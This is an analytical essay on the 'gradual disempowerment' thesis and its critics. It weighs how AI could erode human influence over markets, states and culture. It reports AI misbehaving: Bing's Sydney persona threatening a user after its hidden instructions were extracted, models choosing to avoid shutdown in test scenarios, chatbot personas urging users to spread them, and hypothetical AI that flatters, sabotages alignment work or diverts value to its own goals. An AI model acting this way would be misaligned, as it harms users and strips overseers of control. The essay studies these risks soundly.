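Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can use the links between markets, governments and the public to do harm as well as to correct it. A healthy government might regulate a bad market, and an angry public might replace a bad government, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes. A company that stood to gain from replacing workers could do the same, and each success would give it more money for the next campaign.

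Even a well-meant correction can backfire, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call a *shifted burden*. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to support everyone. If the invented country whose wage taxes fell from 800 to 200 also pays benefits of 1,200 in the later year, its citizens go from paying the state 800 to receiving a net 1,000 from it. Citizens could hurt the government at the start by refusing to work, but ten years later they depend on benefits that it could withhold.

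Redistribution would give people without wages the income they need, but it would also give the state economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. People's welfare would depend on whether the state kept serving them, and they would have little except votes to make it do so. This argument is also about institutions alone, because AI systems matter to it only as a source of taxable profit.

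Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty elsewhere. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they see. Giving voters more direct power over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions.

### What the argument requires of the AI systems

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues write that the decline need not come from any scheme or power grab by AI systems, and conclude that it can happen simply because people and institutions follow their local incentives. This doesn't quite imply that AI values stay fixed, because values can change without a plot. For example, an AI adviser could become more flattering with each update.

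In one sentence, Kulveit and colleagues do hold AI goals fixed, writing that drift can occur "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of ...". For example, a bank's system might approve exactly the loans that meet the bank's criteria and a ministry's system might clear its backlog, yet society could still move away from what people want. In that case, the argument does not require any system's values to change.

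The sentence rules out AI value drift, but it leaves open whether the specifications were good, so the AI's values could be fixed but flawed. The systems in Christiano's 2019 story also pursued the goals that people gave them, and those goals were poor. Elsewhere Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim, that methods of aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. This covers systems that do what their designers really want, although the designers may not want what the public wants.

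In the abstract of the conference version, Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems "may amplify existing misalignments", meaning society's misalignments rather than the AI's. AI may pursue society's bad incentives more effectively than people do. Suppose a tobacco company asks an AI system to increase sales, the same goal its human marketing staff had. The goal and the company's incentive haven't changed, but the AI system tests more messages and finds better ones, so more people smoke.

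This claim therefore requires no change in AI values or in institutions' incentives, and it passes both the fixed-AI test and the fixed-institution test. But the harm is limited as long as institutions need people. A company that depends on its customers cannot ruin all of them, and a state that depends on healthy workers has a reason to intervene. The argument gets from worse products to disempowerment only if institutions also stop depending on people.

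The end states that Kulveit and colleagues imagine are harder to classify. In one, almost all economic activity serves vast computing projects with no human purpose, and they mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. This could happen even if every system served its operator. Perhaps a few owners wanted those projects, in which case most people have lost power to other people. Or perhaps automated firms trade with one another and nobody chose the overall result, as in Critch's story. The AI systems might instead have purposes of their own, which would require their values to have been flawed or to have changed. Kulveit and colleagues do not settle which they mean.

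It is therefore easier to see how workers and citizens could lose their leverage to AI systems with fixed values than how everyone, including the owners, could. Tom Davidson later challenged Kulveit and colleagues on this point, arguing that well-aligned AI would help people prevent that outcome.

### The remedies and what they would fix

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. Most of them apply to institutions, as their diagnosis would suggest.

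| Remedy | Examples | Which drift it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | AI's share of GDP; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; the complexity of laws | Institutional drift; monitoring how deployed systems influence their users could also reveal AI value drift |
| Limit AI influence | Human oversight of critical decisions; limits on AI ownership of assets; progressive taxes on AI revenue | Institutional drift; it also limits the damage that flawed or changing AI could do |
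| Strengthen human influence | Faster and more representative democratic processes; AI output that people can understand; AI delegates that represent people | Institutional drift, but the delegates must have sound and stable values |
| Align the whole system | Research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how people keep their values and agency among many interacting people, institutions and AI systems | Both in principle, though no method exists yet |

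None of these remedies aims mainly to keep AI values constant, but the AI delegates would need constant values. A delegate negotiates or argues for a person, faster than the person could. If it gradually became more agreeable to the other side, or had never quite understood the person, that person would lose influence. This remedy for institutional drift could therefore fail because of AI value drift.

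Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries accept limits, the countries where people have lost the most influence may end up with the most powerful economies. They also say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reports a similarly gloomy simulation result. Measures that let people contest AI decisions, along with a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, delayed the irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. The simulation mainly shows what follows from its author's assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts.

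The shifted-burden argument also applies to the taxes. *Token Taxes* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax could pay for benefits, but it would also give the state another source of income that citizens cannot withhold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. This would keep people in work and preserve skills that might matter a good deal in an emergency. But a state that pays people to take part does not need them in the way it needs taxpayers, and a later government could stop paying.

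### Accumulating harms and the intelligence curse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also rejects the idea that an AI catastrophe must be one sudden event. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her imagined 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The institutions in her scenario break down, whereas those that Kulveit and colleagues describe may run very efficiently while they stop serving people.

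Most of these harms do not require AI values to change, because criminals, propagandists and governments are using the systems for their own ends. Kasirzadeh does treat AI value drift as one possible trigger among several, since she lists subtle shifts in model behaviour, along with the failure of single components, as small disturbances that could make a fragile system collapse. Much of the scenario could also happen while institutions still need people. For example, a forger can make deepfakes in a country with full employment.

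*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is closer to the chapters on the economy and the state. Drago and Laine expect large firms to stop hiring beginners first and then to replace staff level by level, in some firms up to and including the chief executive. Governments and companies that depend on income from AI would then have as little reason to invest in ordinary people as a badly run oil state has.

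Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare to show that technology has previously changed whom rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot riders could dominate the battlefield, and power became concentrated. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power spread while economic inequality fell. A single reading of ancient history is not strong evidence for what AI will do, but the mechanism is the same one Kulveit and colleagues propose for modern states.

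In this account, AI systems serve whoever controls them, and control over AI becomes one of the main sources of power. The argument therefore passes the fixed-AI test and fails the fixed-institution test, and it mostly predicts power concentration. The authors suggest, as one remedy, aligning AI directly with individual users so that people have capable systems working for them. This would change whose wants the AI serves, but it would help only if people kept control of those systems.

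A LessWrong commenter found the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* implausible because it seemed to assume that AI progress would halt just when AI could do every job but was "somehow not dangerous". This is a reasonable complaint about a forecast, although Drago and Laine treat AI catastrophes as a separate danger and put averting them first among their remedies. It is less of a problem for the argument about incentives. If most people could lose their leverage even when AI stays obedient, keeping AI obedient is not enough to protect them.

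### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse. In their accounts, companies gain money, buy influence and gain more money, while nobody pushes back. He finds this hard to believe, because disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

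He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States leaves more to the companies. He expects several paths, some ending in backlash or open conflict.

His claim about feedback is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, and governments respond by increasing it. Her diagram of the gradual path also has a zigzag line, to allow for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests, regulation and revolution, and they ask directly whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They give several reasons why people might fail:

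- Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
- AI may give states more influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for people to organise.
- Surveillance and automated security forces can stop unrest early.
- Firms and countries that hold back may lose to those that do not.

Still, Jedlička is right that explaining why resistance might fail is different from working out what happens when people try it. The obstacles also arise at different times. Surveillance and automated police can stop a revolt only after the state has built them, and a strike loses its force only after employers can manage without the strikers, so workers would still have most of their leverage in the early years. Competition between firms and countries is the only obstacle from the start. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much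 a country would lose by holding back, and if the loss were small, early resistance would have a much better chance.

People may have little to complain about when their resistance would still work. In the simplified model of wages, pay rises before it collapses, so workers who waited for their pay to fall might find that employers no longer needed them. Drago and Laine also worry about timing. They hope AI will eventually help people coordinate, but they expect it to replace workers first.

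Jedlička answers that people act on the harm they expect, before it arrives. For example, depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He calls the large-scale version a *social singularity*, a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If he is right, warnings about gradual disempowerment might help to prevent it. It is unclear whether the warnings would reach enough people in time, and his historical cases are not very encouraging. By his own account, the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and a failed revolt can strengthen those in power.

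He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. If that unrest came after the state had automated its police and no longer needed most people's taxes, the protesters would be in a much weaker position than the textile workers of 1811, whose employers still needed workers and whose government still needed soldiers.

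## Kulveit and colleagues on culture: where AI behaviour may change too

Language models learn from published text, which now includes a great deal written by language models, so each new model may turn out differently from the one before it. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, this sets culture apart from the economy and the state, where the decline could happen without any change in the AI systems' goals. Most of their chapter on culture doesn't depend on this feedback loop, but its most alarming passages may.

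### Ideas that needed people to carry them

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media. Following Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, they treat ideas and customs as *cultural variants*, which compete with one another and spread when people copy them. Some variants, such as recipes, crafts and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion.

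Both kinds needed people to carry them. Communities with useful customs tended to flourish and pass the customs on. Customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others, which limited how much harm an idea could do. People also steer culture deliberately through schools, criticism and content moderation.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that the limit was far from perfect. It worked only after a community had failed, and it depended on other communities with different customs taking over. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that this kind of selection has weakened and that, even without AI, "cultural drift" could end in catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one.

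Culture is also harder to judge than an economy. If societal alignment means producing what people want, a culture that taught people to want whatever it offered would count as perfectly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that one can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. That is reasonable, but it changes the standard from what people want to what is good for them, and people disagree about what that is.

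### Three changes that AI could bring

AI systems could come to produce culture and make up much of its audience. They already help to write songs, stories and essays, and some people turn to them for affection and patience that other people can't supply without limit. As more news and social life passes through AI tools, people who avoid them miss out on more. Writers may also start to cater to AI readers, as they now cater to recommendation algorithms.

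In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence on the states around them. The comparison fits the outcome better than how it would come about, because other people marginalised those cultures by conquest.

Once AI systems create, choose and pass on cultural material, they also affect which variants survive. Variants that machines understand and transmit easily gain an advantage, and a small advantage is enough. Suppose that assistants retell stories, and that a retelling keeps a story's main point 95% of the time if the story is tidy and 90% of the time if it is ambiguous. After 20 retellings, the point survives in 36% of the tidy stories and 12% of the ambiguous ones. If there were equal numbers at the start, readers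 now meet three intact tidy stories for every ambiguous one, although nobody designed the assistants to favour tidiness and no model has changed. (The numbers are invented, and the gap would be smaller if people went back to the original stories.)

The third change is speed. Even if human taste still decided what succeeded, AI systems could test far more messages and find those that exploit human biases, or the most extreme version of an ideology, before people learned to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues call this resistance "cultural antibodies" and point out that societies took decades to develop some resistance to spam and addictive social media.

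In the worst case, AI systems keep spreading an ideology that is destroying its human followers. Ideologies have so far depended on human followers to survive, which limited how much harm they could do to them, and that limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology going without them.

### Which steps need the models to change

The table applies the fixed-AI and fixed-institution tests to these steps. For culture, the fixed-institution test assumes that people are still needed to create, choose and pass on ideas.

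| Step | If AI values never changed | If culture still needed people |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems write and recommend much of what people read | Still happens | Limited, since people make the main choices |
| Ideas that machines handle easily win out | Still happens | Much weaker |
| AI finds persuasive or addictive content faster | Still happens | Still happens |
| An ideology outlives the ruin of its followers | Can happen | Cannot happen |
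| Later models pick up dispositions from earlier models' output | Cannot happen | Still happens |

Models with good values might refuse to spread a ruinous ideology, so spreading one requires models whose values were flawed from the start, or operators who want it spread. Tom Davidson later disputed with Kulveit and colleagues, among other points, whether human buyers would keep culture in check before that happened.

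The last step of the argument no longer fits the fixed-AI reading. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-generated material to end up back in training data, with effects that they call largely enigmatic. In the story example, suppose that developers train the next models on text in which tidy stories are three times as common, and that the survival rates become 97% for tidy stories and 88% for ambiguous ones. Over the next 20 retellings, the tidy stories gain on the ambiguous ones by a factor of seven, compared with three when the models were frozen.

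At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a culture that serves "whatever objectives emerge from the interaction of AI systems". As with their end states for the economy, they don't say whether the systems' own goals have changed, though here that could happen if the systems learned from one another's output. They also worry about content that exploits human energy "towards goals useful to the AI systems", which seems to assume that the systems have their own interests, whether original or acquired later.

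### Sydney

Their example of the training loop is Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for an earlier version, and became emotional, defensive or hostile. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, traced such encounters back to months before the public launch.

Sydney became famous within two weeks. According to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February. By 10 February an article had described how users tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, and on 14 February another described its wild reaction to being shown press coverage. Two days later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published his conversation with it. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney,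 that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. The newspaper put the story on its front page.

Some of this publicity affected the chatbot's answers because it could search the web. One user, Marvin von Hagen, had posted the chatbot's hidden instructions on Twitter. When he asked it five days later what it thought of him, it found his post and threatened him. So an AI system's output can enter the culture and affect the system's later answers without any retraining.

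The coverage also seems to have affected other companies' models. In a passage of *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024) excerpted by Longreads, Roose describes readers sending him screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. Meta's Llama 3, which has no connection to Bing, answered one user's question about him with a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." Kulveit and colleagues add that a larger model in the same family, Llama 3.1 405B, falls into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

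These are anecdotes, and readers had more reason to send Roose a hostile answer than a polite one. The most likely explanation is that the models were trained on text about Sydney. But nobody compared them with models trained without it, and fiction about hostile machines might have been enough to produce a similar character.

A model that can imitate Sydney doesn't necessarily have Sydney's dispositions. Anthropic describes language models as something like authors, who learn from training text to simulate a vast number of characters, both real and fictional. The assistant that users talk to is one of these characters, and Anthropic describes post-training as adjusting how it responds. If this is right, articles about Sydney give the model another character to simulate. They change the model's values, meaning what it does across situations, only if the ordinary assistant becomes more like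 Sydney when nobody has prompted it to.

By that standard, a prompt evoked the behaviour in the Llama 3.1 example. The rant about Roose is less clear, because the quoted question didn't ask for hostility but did mention the person most closely linked to Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues also say that commercial vendors now usually modify their public models to prevent Sydney-like behaviour, so for most users the assistant has, if anything, moved away from it.

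### Spiral personas

Sydney spread mainly because people found it alarming or funny. Two years later, some users were spreading chatbot personas on purpose. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) manually reviewed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to study people who believed they had awakened a being inside a chatbot. The personas had much in common, including a quasi-religious interest in spirals and recursion, so Lopez called them "spiral personas".

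Users spread these personas in several ways. They shared "seeds", short prompts that elicit such a persona, and "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that it can reappear in a new conversation. They often moved a persona to another company's model, in many cases at the persona's suggestion. Some published long manifestos, stating that they wanted to get these ideas into the training data of later models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced something like these personas.

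The seeds and spores work without any change to the model. A user pastes in a text, and the model plays the part it describes. But a change to the model may have started the wave that people then spread this way. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model behind most of them, in May 2024. Cases then rose suddenly at the start of April. Lopez mainly suspects OpenAI's update of 27 March, because the new memory feature arrived only on 10 April, after the rise had begun.

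The evidence for this is weak. The timing fits, but Lopez had no comparison group and no count of how many users never saw such a persona. A search of public posts also finds only the personas that led people to post, so it would miss any that encouraged secrecy.

The phenomenon seems to have depended heavily on one model. Lopez thinks users can get a spiral persona from almost any model if they try, but that GPT-4o was nearly the only one to produce them unprompted. Activity fell noticeably in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August. But OpenAI restored the model within days and new cases continued to appear, so the drop doesn't clearly show that GPT-4o was responsible.

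One commenter objected to the analogy with parasites, arguing that people who post a chatbot's messages because they believe it is sentient, suffering and in need of their help are acting from misguided altruism. An explanation that ignores those beliefs, on this view, is as poor as one that treats the Bible as a text that infects Christians. Lopez replied that a host's good motives don't stop something from being a parasite, and that the chatbots had also encouraged users' inflated sense of their own importance. The commenter is right that users' beliefs explain much of why they spread the messages. In that respect the spiral personas resemble older movements, and they still depend on human hosts.

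Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit, takes up this dependence in *Persona Parasitology* (2026). He argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might sincerely favour peace and cooperation while belonging to a pattern that spreads by harming people. If so, harmful cultural evolution doesn't require AI systems to have bad intentions, or their intentions to have changed.

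He then predicts how harmful a pattern will be from how it travels:

- A persona that depends on a long relationship with one user should do that user little harm, because it needs the user to keep coming back.
- A persona that depends on people promoting it online can do more harm, as long as they remain able to post.
- A pattern that travels through training data needs a person only until the text is online, so it can do the most harm to that person.
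- Patterns that pass directly between AI systems face no pressure to spare people at all.

This applies the older argument about hosts to chatbots. The limit on harm weakens as the pattern needs people less. Douglas thinks different strains should be visible by late 2026, and that if the phenomenon still looks uniform by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. He also lists reasons the analogy may fail. For example, companies replace models within months, and people control the training. He makes testable predictions but presents no new data.

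### What text about AI does to the next model

To show that published text changes a model's default behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most text about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

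They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. They had based some scenarios on articles and other popular sources about AI safety, and had written the synthetic documents to match these. They had based the rest on textbooks, with no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

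| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. The reported errors measure variation across eight versions of the prompt, not across repeated training runs, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be chance.

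Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has been trained on many examples of it, though they report that other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

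This is better evidence of a changed disposition than Sydney or the spiral personas, because the difference appears across thousands of situations without a prompt that evokes a particular character. It also bears directly on training on AI output, since other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents. But the models only chose between two written answers and didn't act on them, and the researchers selected the documents and the direction in which they would push the models. The experiment also didn't measure how far the machine-written text already on the web shifts the next model.

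OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less deliberate case. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality led to the increase because it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers.

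During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where goblins became more common at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks reusing model-written answers as training examples can strengthen such a habit, and it found many goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

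This is first-hand evidence that a habit can reach a later model that never had the setting in which the habit began, though OpenAI did not run a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused answers to measure how much they contributed. The fondness for goblins is a change in the model's default behaviour, which appears without prompting, though it is not a value in any useful sense.

OpenAI could break the loop because it owned every part of it. It withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the company also had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool. No single company could do the same for text that has spread across the web and into its competitors' training data. People noticed the goblins because the word is odd and easy to count, but there would be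 no such word to search for if a model became slightly more inclined to defer to the powerful or to trust other machines.

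## Would aligned AI prevent it? The exchange between Davidson and the paper's authors

The most forceful critics of Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people could lose control of society even if every AI system served them well, and said little about feedback between one model and the next. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, mostly answered no in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), notes he called very rough. In his view, the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, with a few people still in charge.

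Three of the paper's authors, Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, defended it in comments under Davidson's post and in other online discussions of the paper. They discussed some of the same questions as Christiano and Critch did in 2021, but focused more on whom an aligned AI system would be aligned with.

### Why owners and rulers might keep control

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that by default people will still own the machines, even if only a small fraction of people do. Aligned AI advisers could invest on the owners' behalf. In the hypothetical economy where output grew from 100 to 2,000 and wages fell to 6% of output, owners of capital would receive the other 1,880.

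This could change if AI systems earned money of their own. Davidson thinks they would save little, because developers can run another copy whenever a job pays more than its computing costs, and the competition would push pay down to those costs. If AI systems did earn more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. He also sees no reason competition would make owners hand their property to AI. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still collect the profit.

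The point about copying is the weakest of these. One commenter objected that by the same reasoning no company in a competitive market could grow, and Davidson conceded that AI pay would probably stay a little above costs. The commenter also expected such taxes to be hard to collect, since a network of AI systems could pass off its own consumption as business spending. Davidson found this an interesting way for an economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer. But it requires AI systems whose goals differ from their owners', so it is a case of misalignment.

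On culture, Davidson grants that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but he expects people with money to decide what sells. He thinks people exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who are flourishing. He also thinks an ideology that called for human extinction would struggle to find customers.

Davidson's argument about the state is the most important for the thesis. He accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doubts that the people at the top would also lose power. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they can have truthful AI assistants that warn them of what is coming. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for cheating.

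Davidson does think there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though technical alignment is solved. He guesses that they are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but doesn't derive the figure. Krueger objected that this comparison sets too high a bar, since a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson agreed and softened his summary.

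Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned system might serve them better than they would serve themselves. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The two sides disagree partly about what matters. Kulveit and colleagues care whether people have influence, while Davidson cares mainly whether decisions turn out as people would have wanted. A benevolent and competent AI government would satisfy him but still count as disempowerment under their definition.

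### Mild misalignment, and Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a risk when AI systems are persistently somewhat misaligned. Badly misaligned systems would seek power, which is the familiar takeover scenario, and he thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment fails if systems are very well aligned.

Davidson doubts that the middle state would last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, during the years disempowerment would take. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors would be better at the same research, and each generation would improve on the last. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the takeover scenario. Or they might be earning their rewards without caring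 about the result, which he thinks people would probably notice.

It is doubtful that developers would notice misalignment in a system that does well on every test they can think of. In Christiano's 2021 story, each round of repairs taught the systems to look better. Davidson allows that mild misalignment might persist, and that people might learn how to build truthful AI and decide not to.

He then tried to write the best case for the thesis himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt the models for particular markets. The AI systems don't seek power, but they pursue some ends of their own, and companies that deploy them anyway get ahead. People who profit from this excuse it by coming to believe that an AI system's preferences are as good as anyone's, and they stop caring about what happens in 20 years. Sellers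 put less effort into truthfulness and more into flattery.

Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that return less than 1% of the value to their owners and divert the rest to the systems' own goals. Careful people who see the problem keep some control by investing in such systems, but they are a shrinking minority.

Davidson's explanation of why leaders don't stop gradual disempowerment is more specific than most of what he was criticizing. Hundreds of people would have to agree, and they have little selfish reason to do so because they are not going to die. Countries also can't check one another's AI. To confirm that country B's system will keep a promise, country A's system would have to inspect B's training data and code, which B refuses to allow because A's system might pass on what it sees.

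Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. He wrote that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and that won't happen here. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose influence long before they die, when they stop working and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone.

Davidson also considered a scenario in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to make AI truthful but don't sell it, because honest answers embarrass them and customers like flattery. The companies come to believe their own marketing, so even their owners and employees have no honest adviser. A few people who insist on truthful AI might preserve their share of the world's wealth, but that share could be less than 1%, and they would lose any vote on how to use the rest. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. He still judged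 the risk small, because AI has to be truthful on topics where customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other topics. He also thought employees would want honest models for themselves.

Here "solved" means that developers know how to build aligned AI. The systems people use in this story flatter their users, so their values are flawed by the definitions used here. The flaw came from market demand, and AI research could not have removed it unless someone was willing to buy the better product.

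### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit mainly replied, in the comments on Davidson's post, that the two sides were using "aligned" differently. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terribly bad, Kulveit thinks that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment still hold, and that they need not end in power concentration. He accepts that they would not hold if "aligned" meant carrying out what all of humanity would want after learning more and thinking longer. Davidson answered that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

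Kulveit assumes that AI systems inside institutions will serve the institutions, which is different from serving the people who nominally run them. His example is Britain, where officials do many things in the king's name. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what the customs were and could spend the money. In practice he now has neither power, though the name has survived.

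If AI systems in the United States government serve the government in general, Kulveit expects a state in which officials approve whatever the systems give them and no person has real power. If the systems serve the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

Davidson asked what would make the systems side with the state against its leaders, and why the leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why the systems, if they did serve the state, wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people.

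The fight against dictatorship that Kulveit predicts suggests an answer to the first question. People who fear that a president will misuse an army of obedient machines will want the machines to follow laws and procedures, whoever is in office. If they succeed, they also make it harder for any office-holder to change the systems' course later. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered this possibility when he discussed the paper with Kulveit, but remained sceptical because he thought people would ask an AI system where such an arrangement was heading before they adopted it.

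The second question is harder for Kulveit. A system that sincerely pursued the protection of citizens would not marginalize them. His argument holds only if the institution's working interests, such as revenue and survival, shape the AI more than the institution's stated purposes do. That is plausible, since organisations write their procedures around what they measure, but he does not show it.

The table lays out how the result depends on whose wishes the systems follow.

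| Whose wishes the AI follows | Who may lose influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One owner or ruler | Nearly everyone else | Power concentration |
| An institution, whoever holds office | Citizens, and perhaps the office-holders | Disempowerment of everyone, if nobody can redirect the institution |
| Each user separately | People who need others to cooperate | Depends on whether users can reach agreements |
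| Humanity as a whole, after reflection | Nobody, unless people would agree to it after reflection | Neither |

Kulveit challenged the economic argument in a similar way, saying that owning shares protects people only as long as a state enforces property rights, and that taxing AI helps them only if a state passes on the money. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf answered that wages limit the damage, because someone who loses their savings but can work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. This is a good answer, and it doesn't involve the goals of any AI system. But it shows that most people would become vulnerable, which Davidson had already accepted.

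The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant pointed out that the barrier applies at least as strongly to AI systems. Davidson concluded that the barrier favours people who are allowed to invest over everyone else, so this exchange also ended with a concern about power concentration.

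Kulveit had a stronger point about culture. Davidson relies on customers to reward culture that is good for them, but culture largely shapes what customers want. According to Kulveit, people with almost no money run anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks, though he is more than ten million times as rich. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and so would control what shapes their preferences.

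The reply to Davidson was that people already produce clickbait. When a company publishes whatever gets the most clicks, its shareholders own the system and it does what they ask, but none of them chose the resulting culture. Davidson's point about ownership shows who receives the money, but not that anyone controls the resulting culture.

### How kings lost their power

A commenter objected to the royal example because British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who gave up most royal powers. After the American Revolution and the execution of Louis XVI, British kings wisely gave up what was left when Parliament asked. The commenter argued that the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed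 by the peaceful surrender of the rest, which is much closer to the traditional scenario.

The objection is right about how the power moved, and it undermines the example as a precedent for a slow and unnoticed loss. But Kulveit had used the example to show that formal power may stop translating into real power, and that holds whether or not the change was violent. However, the kings lost their power to Parliament, which consisted of people, so the example is better evidence that nominal rulers can become figureheads than that nobody is left in charge behind them.

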